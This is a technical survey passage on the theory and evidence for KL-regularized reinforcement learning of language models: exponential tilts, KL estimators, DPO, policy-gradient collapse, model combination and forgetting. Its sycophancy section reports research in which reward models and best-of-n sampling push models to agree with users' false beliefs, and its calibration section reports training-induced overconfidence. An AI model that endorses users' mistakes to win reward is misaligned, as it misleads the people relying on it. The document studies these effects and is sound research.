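If f is uncorrelated with reward under the base model, its average doesn't move at first, but it may move as β falls further. The average stays fixed at every β if it is the same at every reward level. Otherwise, the direction of change can reverse as β falls. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction earns a reward of 1, while 2% of the agreeing responses earn 5 and the rest earn 0. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.1 against 1, and its share falls to 43% at β = 2. At β = 1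 its share rises to 59%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few responses that earn 5.

Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n sampling to a fine-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on those where correction did. Best-of-n is not an exponential tilt, but they proved a similar covariance formula for it. They have weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, from a comparison in which a model trained with it was more sycophantic than a supervised model.

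A developer can hold a feature fixed by adding a constraint. Shapira and colleagues project the tilt again onto the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does. The result is another tilt, for a reward with a fixed penalty on agreement. In the example above at β = 1, subtracting 0.37 from the reward of every agreeing response returns their share to 50%. Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but did not train a model with it, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

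### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory that predicts calibration after pretraining or SFT, which both use maximum likelihood. The theory doesn't predict calibration after RLHF or RLVR, but it doesn't rule it out either.

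For RLHF, the covariance rule shows how an exact projection could cause the loss. Suppose a reward model adds one unit for confident wording, whether or not the answer is right, and the base model words 60% of its answers confidently. At β = 0.5, the tilt raises this to 92%. If wording and correctness were unrelated in the base model, the tilt doesn't change accuracy, so the model becomes overconfident.

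A correctness reward leads to a different prediction. Suppose the base model is right half the time, and states an average confidence of 90% when right and 70% when wrong. The tilt preserves the distribution of responses among correct responses and among incorrect ones, so these two averages stay fixed. At β = 0.5, accuracy rises from 50% to 88.1%, while average confidence rises only from 80% to 87.6%, so the 30-point gap between them almost disappears. In general, average stated confidence on the training prompts can't rise by more points than accuracy, because the two group averages differ by at most 100 points.

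Measurements of RLVR show the opposite. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

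This doesn't directly contradict the prediction, because the test problems differed from the training problems and the confidence measure used the probabilities the model gave its own output. Those probabilities depend on the policy, and the covariance rule applies only to fixed features. Even so, an exact tilt would not make a model more certain of wrong answers on its training prompts, since it lowers the probability of every incorrect response. The rise in overconfidence must therefore come from how training generalizes to new problems or from its failure to reach the tilt.

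Ma and colleagues instead attribute it to the objective. They state that without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. They prove only that some optimal policy does, since spreading probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. They also derive a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration when a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively correlated with correctness. But they hold accuracy fixed inside the calibration loss, so the derivation omits the improvement in calibration from higher accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that calibration worsens under GRPO-style training, and attributes this to updates that take only the reward into account.

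### How far can any event move?

The covariance rule requires knowing how a feature relates to the reward. A KL budget limits the change even without that knowledge. Let E be any set of responses, such as the unsafe ones, with probability p under the base model and q under the policy. *ThinkSafe* (2026) splits the divergence into three parts:

KL(π‖π0) = kl(q‖p) + q KL(π(·|E)‖π0(·|E)) + (1 − q) KL(π(·|not E)‖π0(·|not E))

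where kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the binary KL, the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The other two terms cannot be negative, so KL(π‖π0) is at least kl(q‖p). *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this bound to find the minimum divergence needed to reach a given success rate. The bound holds for every policy, however it was trained. A tilt whose reward is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere reaches it exactly, so no tighter general bound exists.

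Pinsker's inequality, |q − p| ≤ √(KL/2), is simpler but looser. The table compares the two bounds for a budget of 0.1 nats.

| Base probability | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Highest by Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.0% | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 8.1% | 23.4% |

Eliminating a behavior that occurs 1% of the time adds only 0.01 nats of KL divergence. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a model has kept its rare but useful responses, such as admitting that a question has no answer.

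Large KL budgets allow much larger changes. Pinsker's inequality gives no information from 2 nats upward, and a budget of log(1/p) is enough to make an event with probability p under the base model certain. With 10 nats, a policy could always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 responses.

A similar limit applies to averages. Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails under the base model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2 KL). The same argument covers length or any other feature with such tails. For a normally distributed feature, a KL divergence of 0.5 nats allows a shift of at most one standard deviation.

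Pinsker's inequality still holds when the change in probability and the KL are both averaged over a set of prompts. This averaged bound doesn't limit changes on prompts outside the set, where the KL may be much larger.

### A test with hints

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, October 2026) examines a case where the effect of the tilt can be predicted exactly. A multiple-choice question comes with a hint, such as a claim that a professor thinks the answer is C. Training gives a reward R whenever the model chooses the hinted answer, right or wrong, with a KL penalty of strength β. Tilting raises the log odds of the hinted answer by exactly R/β and leaves the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged. For each answer, the distribution of the reasoning that leads to it also stays the same.

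Researchers tested this on a small three-layer transformer with 800 synthetic questions. For each question, the model wrote four intermediate states and one of four answers, so there were only 1,024 possible outputs and the researchers could compute every probability exactly. They first taught the model to answer without hints and with hints from two sources, one informative and one not. They then rewarded it for following either source, with R = 1 and β = 0.6. The predicted effect is to raise the log odds of the hinted answer by 1.67, which would take its probability from 25% to 64%.

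In the version of the experiment where a source's hints were equally informative on every question, the reverse KL from the exact optimum, averaged over questions and hints, fell from 0.216 to 0.030 nats over 5,000 updates. A policy's shortfall in the objective is β times this divergence, so the shortfall fell from 0.130 to 0.018.

The proportions among the other answers changed little. The researchers took the answer distribution from before the reward training and tilted only the hinted answer, fitting the size of the tilt separately for each case. This accounted for 96.6–97.6% of the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after training. Because they fitted the size of the tilt, this result supports the claim that the proportions were preserved, but not the predicted rise of 1.67.

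The conditions were easier than in ordinary fine-tuning because the researchers computed the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from samples, and all 800 questions appeared in training. They analyzed the model at 5,000 updates because its response curves resembled those of real language models, so 0.030 nats is not an estimate of how close training could get. Answers to the same questions without hints drifted substantially, although the training objective did not include them.

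Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in three released models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. They compared each model's answers to 800 questions with and without a hint. Tilting only the hinted answer accounted for 95–99% of the divergence. The other answers roughly kept their proportions, though in Qwen odds of 3 to 1 between two of them became about 3.5 to 1. A hint attributed to the user's dog raised the log odds of the hinted answer by an average of 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma. Each comparison was between two prompts given to the same finished model. The researchers did not have the checkpoints to compare each model with its base, so the pattern is consistent with KL-regularized training on a reward for following hints but doesn't establish that such training caused it.

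## Does real training reach the projection?

Real training only approximates the exponential tilt. A run stops after a limited number of updates and estimates each update from a small sample of responses. Many programs also follow the gradient of a different penalty from the one their developers intended. RLVR often uses no KL penalty, in which case the tilt is not the target.

### Limited training and sampling error

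On-policy training learns only from the responses it samples. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and the algorithm samples five responses to it per update. About 95% of the time all five are wrong, and GRPO gets no reward signal from the problem because all five get the same reward. At β = 0.1, the exact tilt would solve it 99.6% of the time. A run can approach that figure only by returning to the problem many times or by learning something useful from other problems.

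Training programs also estimate the KL(π‖π0) penalty from sampled responses, because there are too many possible responses to compute it exactly.

### KL estimators and their gradients

Let ρ be the probability of a sampled token under the base model divided by its probability under the policy. Two estimators are common:

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both average to the reverse KL over the policy's own samples, because ρ averages to 1. K1 is the log ratio that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the reward. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

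A correct estimate of the KL can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. The correct gradient includes both effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward treats it as a fixed number and captures only the change in frequency, while adding it to the loss and differentiating captures only the change in the estimate.

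Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived the gradient for each combination and tested all four in on-policy training.

| Estimator and position | Penalty whose gradient it follows | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |
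| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Collapsed |

With K1 in the loss, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy toward the base model. K3 in the reward is worse because its gradient is that of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. Near the base model the two are almost equal, so there is almost no penalty. Farther away, the forward KL grows without limit as the policy stops giving responses that the base model gives, so subtracting it rewards the policy for dropping them. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to the high bias and variance of this gradient.

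K3 in the loss is the usual choice in GRPO. Its effect is easiest to see when a response is a single token, since the objective is then the expected reward minus β KL(π0‖π). Setting the derivatives to zero gives the optimum

π(y) = β π0(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. In the five-output example at β = 0.5, this policy succeeds 80.9% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the tilt. At β = 0.1 the figures are 95.2% and 99.995%. The formula depends on the response only through π0 and r, so equally rewarded responses still keep their relative probabilities. For longer responses this is no longer guaranteed, because the program averages the token-level forward KL over partial responses written by the policy, and those change during training.

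In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They tested the models on other mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss made both models unstable at some values of β.

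K1 in the reward gave the most accurate models. At β = 0.05, it beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and in a further test with Qwen, both versions also beat K3 used only in the loss.

These comparisons used the same β for both methods, although the forward and reverse penalties differ in strength at a given β. Since a lower β generally gave higher accuracy, some of the advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. The study also did not measure how close a policy came to its tilt, which can't be inferred from accuracy.

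The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the responses come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training became unstable without a penalty and stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even with β at only 0.005. None of the four combinations has the correct gradient in this setting, so the penalty may have stabilized training without leading to the tilt.

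### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same tilt without sampling from the policy during training. Solving the formula for the tilt for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π_β(y) / π0(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown term β log Z cancels. DPO replaces π_β with the policy being trained and minimizes the average of

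−log σ(β log [π(y_chosen) / π0(y_chosen)] − β log [π(y_rejected) / π0(y_rejected)])

over a fixed set of comparisons. The minimum is the tilt if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons link all the possible responses, and the network can represent any distribution.

Real datasets leave most responses out. Suppose the dataset for the five-output example compares only the second output, which is correct, with the fourth, which is incorrect. At β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the second output is 6.5 times as probable as the fourth, as it is under the tilt. A policy that gives the second output 3.9% of the time, the fourth 0.6% and the incorrect fifth 95.5% has the same loss as the tilt, but its value under the penalized objective is −0.56, compared with 0.717 for the tilt. On-policy training would frequently sample the fifth output and lower its probability.

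The penalty can also lose its effect. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their probabilities widens, and no positive β limits that gap. This happens whenever the data contain only one comparison of each pair.

DPO fits the observed choices by maximum likelihood, so it is an M-projection of the distribution of choices onto the choice probabilities that the network can produce. If the network cannot represent the tilt, the result generally differs from both the I-projection and the M-projection of the tilt.

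### The alternating-projection theorem

Without a KL penalty, all policies that are always correct earn the same reward, so where training ends depends on the base model and the algorithm. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argued that on-policy training still ends at a projection. In their experiments on forgetting, GRPO with a correctness reward and no KL penalty left models closer to the base model than SFT did at similar accuracy.

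Their argument concerns policy gradient methods, which move the parameters in the direction that increases the expected reward. Let J be the current success rate and π* the current policy conditioned on success. With a reward of 0 or 1, the gradient of the expected reward is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) = J Σ_y π*(y) ∇ log π(y)

The right-hand side is J times the gradient for fitting the network to π* by maximum likelihood. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore describe training as a repeated cycle:

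1. Condition the current policy on success, which is an I-projection onto the set of always-correct distributions.
2. Fit the network to the result by maximum likelihood, which is an M-projection onto the policies it can represent.

They prove that this cycle converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL(π‖π0) among those the network can represent. If the network can represent any distribution, the first cycle produces the filtered model and later cycles change nothing.

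The proof assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, that each gives every response some probability, and that one of them is always correct. These assumptions conflict whenever an incorrect response exists, because an always-correct policy must give it zero probability. The theorem can therefore only be about policies that the family approaches in the limit.

Even in that form it fails for some exponential families. Suppose a model decides independently whether to use each of two methods, and succeeds if it uses at least one. The base model uses the first method 50% of the time and the second 40%. The closest always-correct policy in this family uses the first method every time and leaves the second at 40%. Its KL divergence from the base model is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

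The cycle ends somewhere else. Successful responses contain both methods more often than responses in general, so each cycle raises both rates:

| Cycle | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | 81% | 65% |
| 3 | 87% | 70% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

Each cycle divides both rates by the current success rate, so their ratio stays at 5 to 4. The limit has a divergence of 1.028 nats, well above the minimum, although every projection in the cycle was exact. The second method became twice as common because it often occurred alongside success, even though the first method alone would have been enough to succeed.

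Actual training also departs from the cycle because each policy gradient update takes only one small step toward π* before the algorithm samples again. A full M-projection would continue until the fit was as good as possible. The proof allows inexact projections only if their errors have a finite sum.

GRPO also gives incorrect responses negative weights by subtracting the average reward. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by these weights doesn't produce a distribution, so there is nothing to project. Shenfeld and colleagues reply that subtracting an average leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is correct for a single exact step, but a complete fit with negative weights could lower its loss forever by making incorrect responses less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks are not generally exponential families, which may prevent exact convergence.

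Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. On science questions, they compared two on-policy methods, GRPO and a version of policy gradient that learns only from correct responses, with two methods that use fixed data, one with negative examples and one without. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the fixed-data methods at a lower KL divergence from the base model. On-policy sampling therefore kept the policy closer to the base model, with or without negative examples, but the experiments don't establish that the policy was the closest one possible.

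### Plain and natural gradients

The five-output example shows where small gradient steps lead. Give each output its own adjustable number z_y, called a logit, and let its probability be proportional to exp(z_y). Plain gradient ascent on the success rate J changes each logit at the rate

dz_y/dt = π_y (r_y − J)

At the base model, J is 0.5 and the five rates are 0.05, 0.11, 0.09, −0.125 and −0.125. All three correct outputs gain, but the second gains most because the policy samples it most often. For any two correct outputs y and y′,

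d/dt log (π_y / π_y′) = (1 − J)(π_y − π_y′)

The likelier output therefore pulls ahead, although the two earn the same reward. A filtered model would keep their ratio fixed.

Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the logits. This removes the factor π_y, and the log-ratio of any two outputs y and y′ changes at the rate r_y − r_y′, so equally correct outputs keep their ratio. After time t the policy is exactly the tilt with β = 1/t, and it approaches the filtered model as t grows.

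The table compares the two at the same success rates.

| Success rate | Gradient | Correct outputs | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | Natural | 0.176, 0.388, 0.317 | 0.328 |
| 88.1% | Plain | 0.105, 0.485, 0.291 | 0.357 |
| 99% | Natural | 0.198, 0.436, 0.356 | 0.637 |
| 99% | Plain | 0.038, 0.781, 0.170 | 0.905 |

At 88.1%, the plain gradient's KL is only 0.029 nats above the minimum, so a model can be close to the projection in KL even though the odds between its first two correct outputs have doubled. By 99%, the second output is 20 times as probable as the first, up from 2.2 times. If training continued forever, the second output would take all the probability.

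The example also shows why the proof's allowance for inexact steps doesn't help. When the network can represent any distribution, each step's error is at least log(1/J), with J measured after the step. Under the plain gradient, the failure rate falls no faster than 1/t, so the errors sum to infinity, whereas under the natural gradient the rate falls exponentially and the sum is finite.

A KL penalty changes where plain gradient training converges. The logits stop moving only when r(y) − β log [π(y)/π0(y)] is the same for every output, which is true only of the tilt. But at the start the policy equals the base model, so the penalty doesn't affect the gradient and the five rates are the same as before. The ratio of 2.2 first rises, and returns to that value only as training converges. With the natural gradient and a penalty, the policy is an exact tilt throughout, and stopping early gives a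 tilt with a larger β.

Neither calculation describes a real language model exactly, because responses share parameters and optimizers rescale the gradient. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes RLVR with similar equations, which imply that training can lower the probability of a correct strategy that is less general than the alternatives. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also illustrates how early advantages grow.

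### Is collapse inevitable?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derived the same equation for the plain gradient. They argued for the stronger conclusion that maximizing expected reward must concentrate a policy on a few outcomes, whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm.

The collapse comes from combining an unpenalized objective with the plain gradient. The natural gradient maximizes the same expected reward but preserves the relative probabilities of equally good outputs. A KL penalty at any positive β also prevents complete collapse, provided that training converges and the base model gives several outcomes some probability. The paper's abstract describes log-ratios that change in line with differences in reward, which is the natural gradient's rule, but its theorem proves the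 plain gradient's rule, which has an extra factor of probability.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the sampled group. In the idealized case, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. In the five-output example, this would give each correct output a probability of one third and erase the base model's preferences among them. The result is more diverse than the filtered model but farther from the base model, at 0.745 nats instead of 0.693.

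They tested the remedy on Gemma-3 4B with reasoning problems that have many valid answers, keeping a KL penalty in every method. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the remedy raised the share of valid answers that appeared among the model's samples from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing block structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. Frequency weighting therefore matters in practice, even with a penalty. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed.

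### Predicting the course of training

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation in which average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The natural gradient gives this rule when the algorithm divides rewards by that standard deviation, as GRPO does. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equation predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. This supports the equation for average reward, but it doesn't show that responses with equal rewards kept the same relative probabilities.

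*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to traits that the reward doesn't measure. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, traits positively correlated with the reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became less common. The covariance formula for the tilt is a special case of the Price equation, but the basic equation holds for any reweighting of existing responses, not only a tilt. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that training follows the projection.

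*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It concerns how traits change during training, which is a separate question from whether the final policy is the closest one to the base model.

### Combining trained models

A more direct test of the tilt uses models trained on different rewards. If every model reaches its tilt with the same β, then log [π_k(y)/π0(y)] equals r_k(y)/β minus a constant. The tilt for a combined reward Σ_k α_k r_k must then be

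π(y) ∝ π0(y) Π_k [π_k(y) / π0(y)]^{α_k}

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, used this formula to predict the result of reinforcement learning on a combined reward without running it. They trained small Qwen3 models on single rewards, combined the models' next-token probabilities, and compared the combination with a model trained on the combined reward. Applying the formula token by token is an approximation, because normalizing each token's probabilities separately isn't the same as normalizing the probabilities of whole responses.

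The predictions were often good. For mathematics models rewarded for both correctness and length, the combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. The best single-reward model could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

| Training of the models | Combined rewards tested | Closer to the target than the base model was | Median KL from the target, relative to the base model's |
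|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rule-based rewards | 32 | 32 | 0.24 |
| PPO, four reward models | 8 | 8 | 0.29 |
| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| DPO, rule-based rewards | 32 | 13 | 1.05 |

PPO is another common policy gradient algorithm, used here with the KL penalty in the reward. For the PPO models, the formula recovered 78–108% of the trained model's reward gain without adjustment. For the rule-based rewards, it underestimated the change until Hamidieh and colleagues strengthened the combination. They explain that these training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so the strength of the tilt no longer depends on that scale, although the formula requires it to.

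With DPO, the adjusted combination matched the reward but was usually no closer to the trained model than the base model was. A possible reason is that DPO trains on fixed comparisons, which leave much of the distribution undetermined, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The successes are only partial evidence that training reaches the projection. Models that all stopped early at weaker tilts would combine equally well, after an adjustment for strength. The first steps along the plain gradient are also proportional to the reward, so short runs could pass the test without following the curve of tilts.

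Hamidieh and colleagues also found evidence that trained models are not exact tilts. They compared the log-ratios of 20 GRPO models with the 20 rewards used to train them, after subtracting each prompt's average. If the models were exact tilts with a common β, their log-ratios would equal the rewards divided by β, and both sets would vary along the same number of directions. Instead, the log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards.

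## Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Among models fine-tuned for the same task, those that move further from the base model usually forget more. Across different tasks and starting models, the relation is much weaker. The projection geometry alone doesn't predict this relation, because a projection minimizes divergence on the training prompts, while forgetting happens on prompts the objective leaves out.

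### The RL's Razor experiments

The main evidence comes from experiments that Shenfeld and colleagues ran alongside their theorem on alternating projections. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use (writing calls to outside programs). On each task they compared SFT with GRPO, which used a correctness reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

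SFT needs worked solutions, but the mathematics dataset contained only final answers. So the researchers sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept one that reached the right answer. This worked for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o supplied correct solutions for all the science questions.

A run that learns little of the new task may also forget little, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. The researchers trained many models with different learning rates and other settings, and kept those within two accuracy points of the best trade-off between new and old performance. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their old performance than the SFT models. Larger models also forgot when trained with SFT. On the science questions, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost substantial old performance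 by the time they reached high accuracy.

The robot experiment used OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm. The new task was to pick up a can in a simulator, and the old task was to open and close drawers. SFT used ten successful attempts by another robot model from each of 100 starting positions. Reinforcement learning used a simple policy gradient method with a reward for success, again without a KL penalty. It preserved the old skill better than SFT did here too.

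### A small model with many correct answers

To test possible predictors of forgetting on many more runs, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task called ParityMNIST. The inputs are images of handwritten digits, and an answer is correct if it has the same parity as the digit. For an image of a 3, the labels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all correct, so a model can reach full accuracy with many different distributions over labels.

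The network had three layers and ten outputs. The researchers trained it on 500 digit images, each labeled with a random digit of the correct parity, and on 500 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing in ten categories. An extra input marked each image's task. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

The experiment compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, with several kinds of SFT. One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. If the base model gave each of the five labels with the correct parity a probability of 20%, learning the first dataset perfectly would require a reverse KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats, and learning the second would require log 2.5, or 0.92 nats. Neither change would improve accuracy, because this base model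 would already always be correct.

The researchers used 15 learning rates and collected about 500 runs and checkpoints for each method. When they plotted forgetting against the forward KL on the parity task, the results from the methods fell close to a single curve. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve explains.

| Change from the base model | R² |
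|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |

Changes in the outputs predicted forgetting better than changes in the weights. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that longer or more aggressive training increases both KL and forgetting. Such training would also change the weights more. The researchers also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. They traced the apparent sparsity to a low-precision number format that rounded small updates to zero. With higher precision, the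 sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

In the toy experiment, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, at 0.93, although Shenfeld and colleagues concluded that no other measure came close to forward KL. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence for KL divergence in general than for the forward direction in particular.

In the language models, forward KL on the new task explained forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The researchers write in their abstract that this divergence determines the degree of forgetting, but it leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. They also acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old knowledge.

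### Training toward the closest correct distribution

The SFT datasets for ParityMNIST were arbitrary, so the researchers also tried SFT on labels drawn from an "oracle" distribution, the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. SFT on these labels forgot less than GRPO. In another test, they trained a network by SFT on the outputs of a GRPO-trained model, and it matched that model on both tasks to within noise. SFT therefore doesn't always forget more than reinforcement learning, and how much it forgets depends a lot on the distribution of answers it learns from.

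The stated definition of the oracle is flawed. It minimizes the forward KL, KL(π0‖q), over distributions q that give wrong labels no probability. But a network like this base model gives every label some probability, so for every image the divergence is infinite for all such q, and none is closest.

Taking a limit repairs the definition. If q must give the wrong labels a small total probability ε, the q that minimizes the forward KL keeps the base model's proportions among the correct labels and among the wrong ones. As ε falls to zero, the divergence grows without bound, but q approaches the filtered model. Minimizing the reverse KL gives the filtered model directly. Sakana AI, a research company, published code to replicate the toy experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues. The oracle labels in that code follow the filtered model, which is the base model's probabilities restricted to correct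 labels.

The oracle is therefore the I-projection of the base model onto the always-correct distributions. Its success is direct evidence, though only in a small network, that training toward the projection reduces forgetting. GRPO's weaker result fits the earlier finding that policy gradients don't generally reach the projection. We can't tell from this experiment which property of the oracle labels helped, because they were more varied than the other SFT labels and also closer to the base model in both directions of KL.

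### Learning also increases the divergence

Part of the forward KL comes from learning the new task. If A is the base model's success rate and μ the trained model's, then

KL(π0‖π) = kl(A‖μ) + A KL(π0(·|correct)‖π(·|correct)) + (1 − A) KL(π0(·|wrong)‖π(·|wrong))

The first term depends only on the two success rates. The other two measure changes in the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward, and they are zero for an exact tilt. Even then, the forward KL grows without limit as the success rate approaches 100%. A large forward KL can therefore mean that a model has learned the task very well, that it has dropped many acceptable answers, or both.

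*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates these causes by comparing a policy with the tilt that has the same success rate. The policy's excess forward KL is the sum of the last two terms. The paper concludes that this excess causes more forgetting, but only by assuming that forgetting grows with forward KL. A test of the projection view would have to check whether, among models with equal success rates, those with a larger excess forget more. The oracle experiment comes close to this.

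### Weaker correlations in other studies

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that GRPO forgets less than SFT. They then measured the forward KL on the new task for two small models and three tasks: instruction following, multiple-choice general knowledge, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary SFT used correct responses from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while "self-SFT" used the initial model's own correct responses. Each cell in the table gives the forward KL, followed by the average number of points lost on other tasks.

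| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

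In every row, GRPO has both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less reliably across tasks. Llama moved by 70.6 nats when trained with GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen moved by 3.0 nats in self-SFT on general knowledge and lost 14 points.

Over all 18 models, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. A straight line therefore has an R² of 0.27, well below the 0.71 in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the very large KL values for Countdown. Using the logarithm of the KL raises the correlation to 0.62 and the R² to 0.39. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so measurement error may also have weakened the measured correlation.

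*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) found no consistent relation between distance from the base model and forgetting when models were taught new facts. The study trained models on synthetic news articles and on biomedical documents. For two of the models, it compared the KL per token on the training data with the losses in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive after training on the news articles, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative after training on the biomedical documents, with the lowest at −0.55.

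Each of these correlations is based on only six fine-tuned models. Two unrelated quantities measured on six models would show a correlation of at least 0.55 in absolute value about a quarter of the time. The results therefore don't refute the relation, but they show that it isn't strong enough to appear reliably when a developer is choosing among a few training methods.

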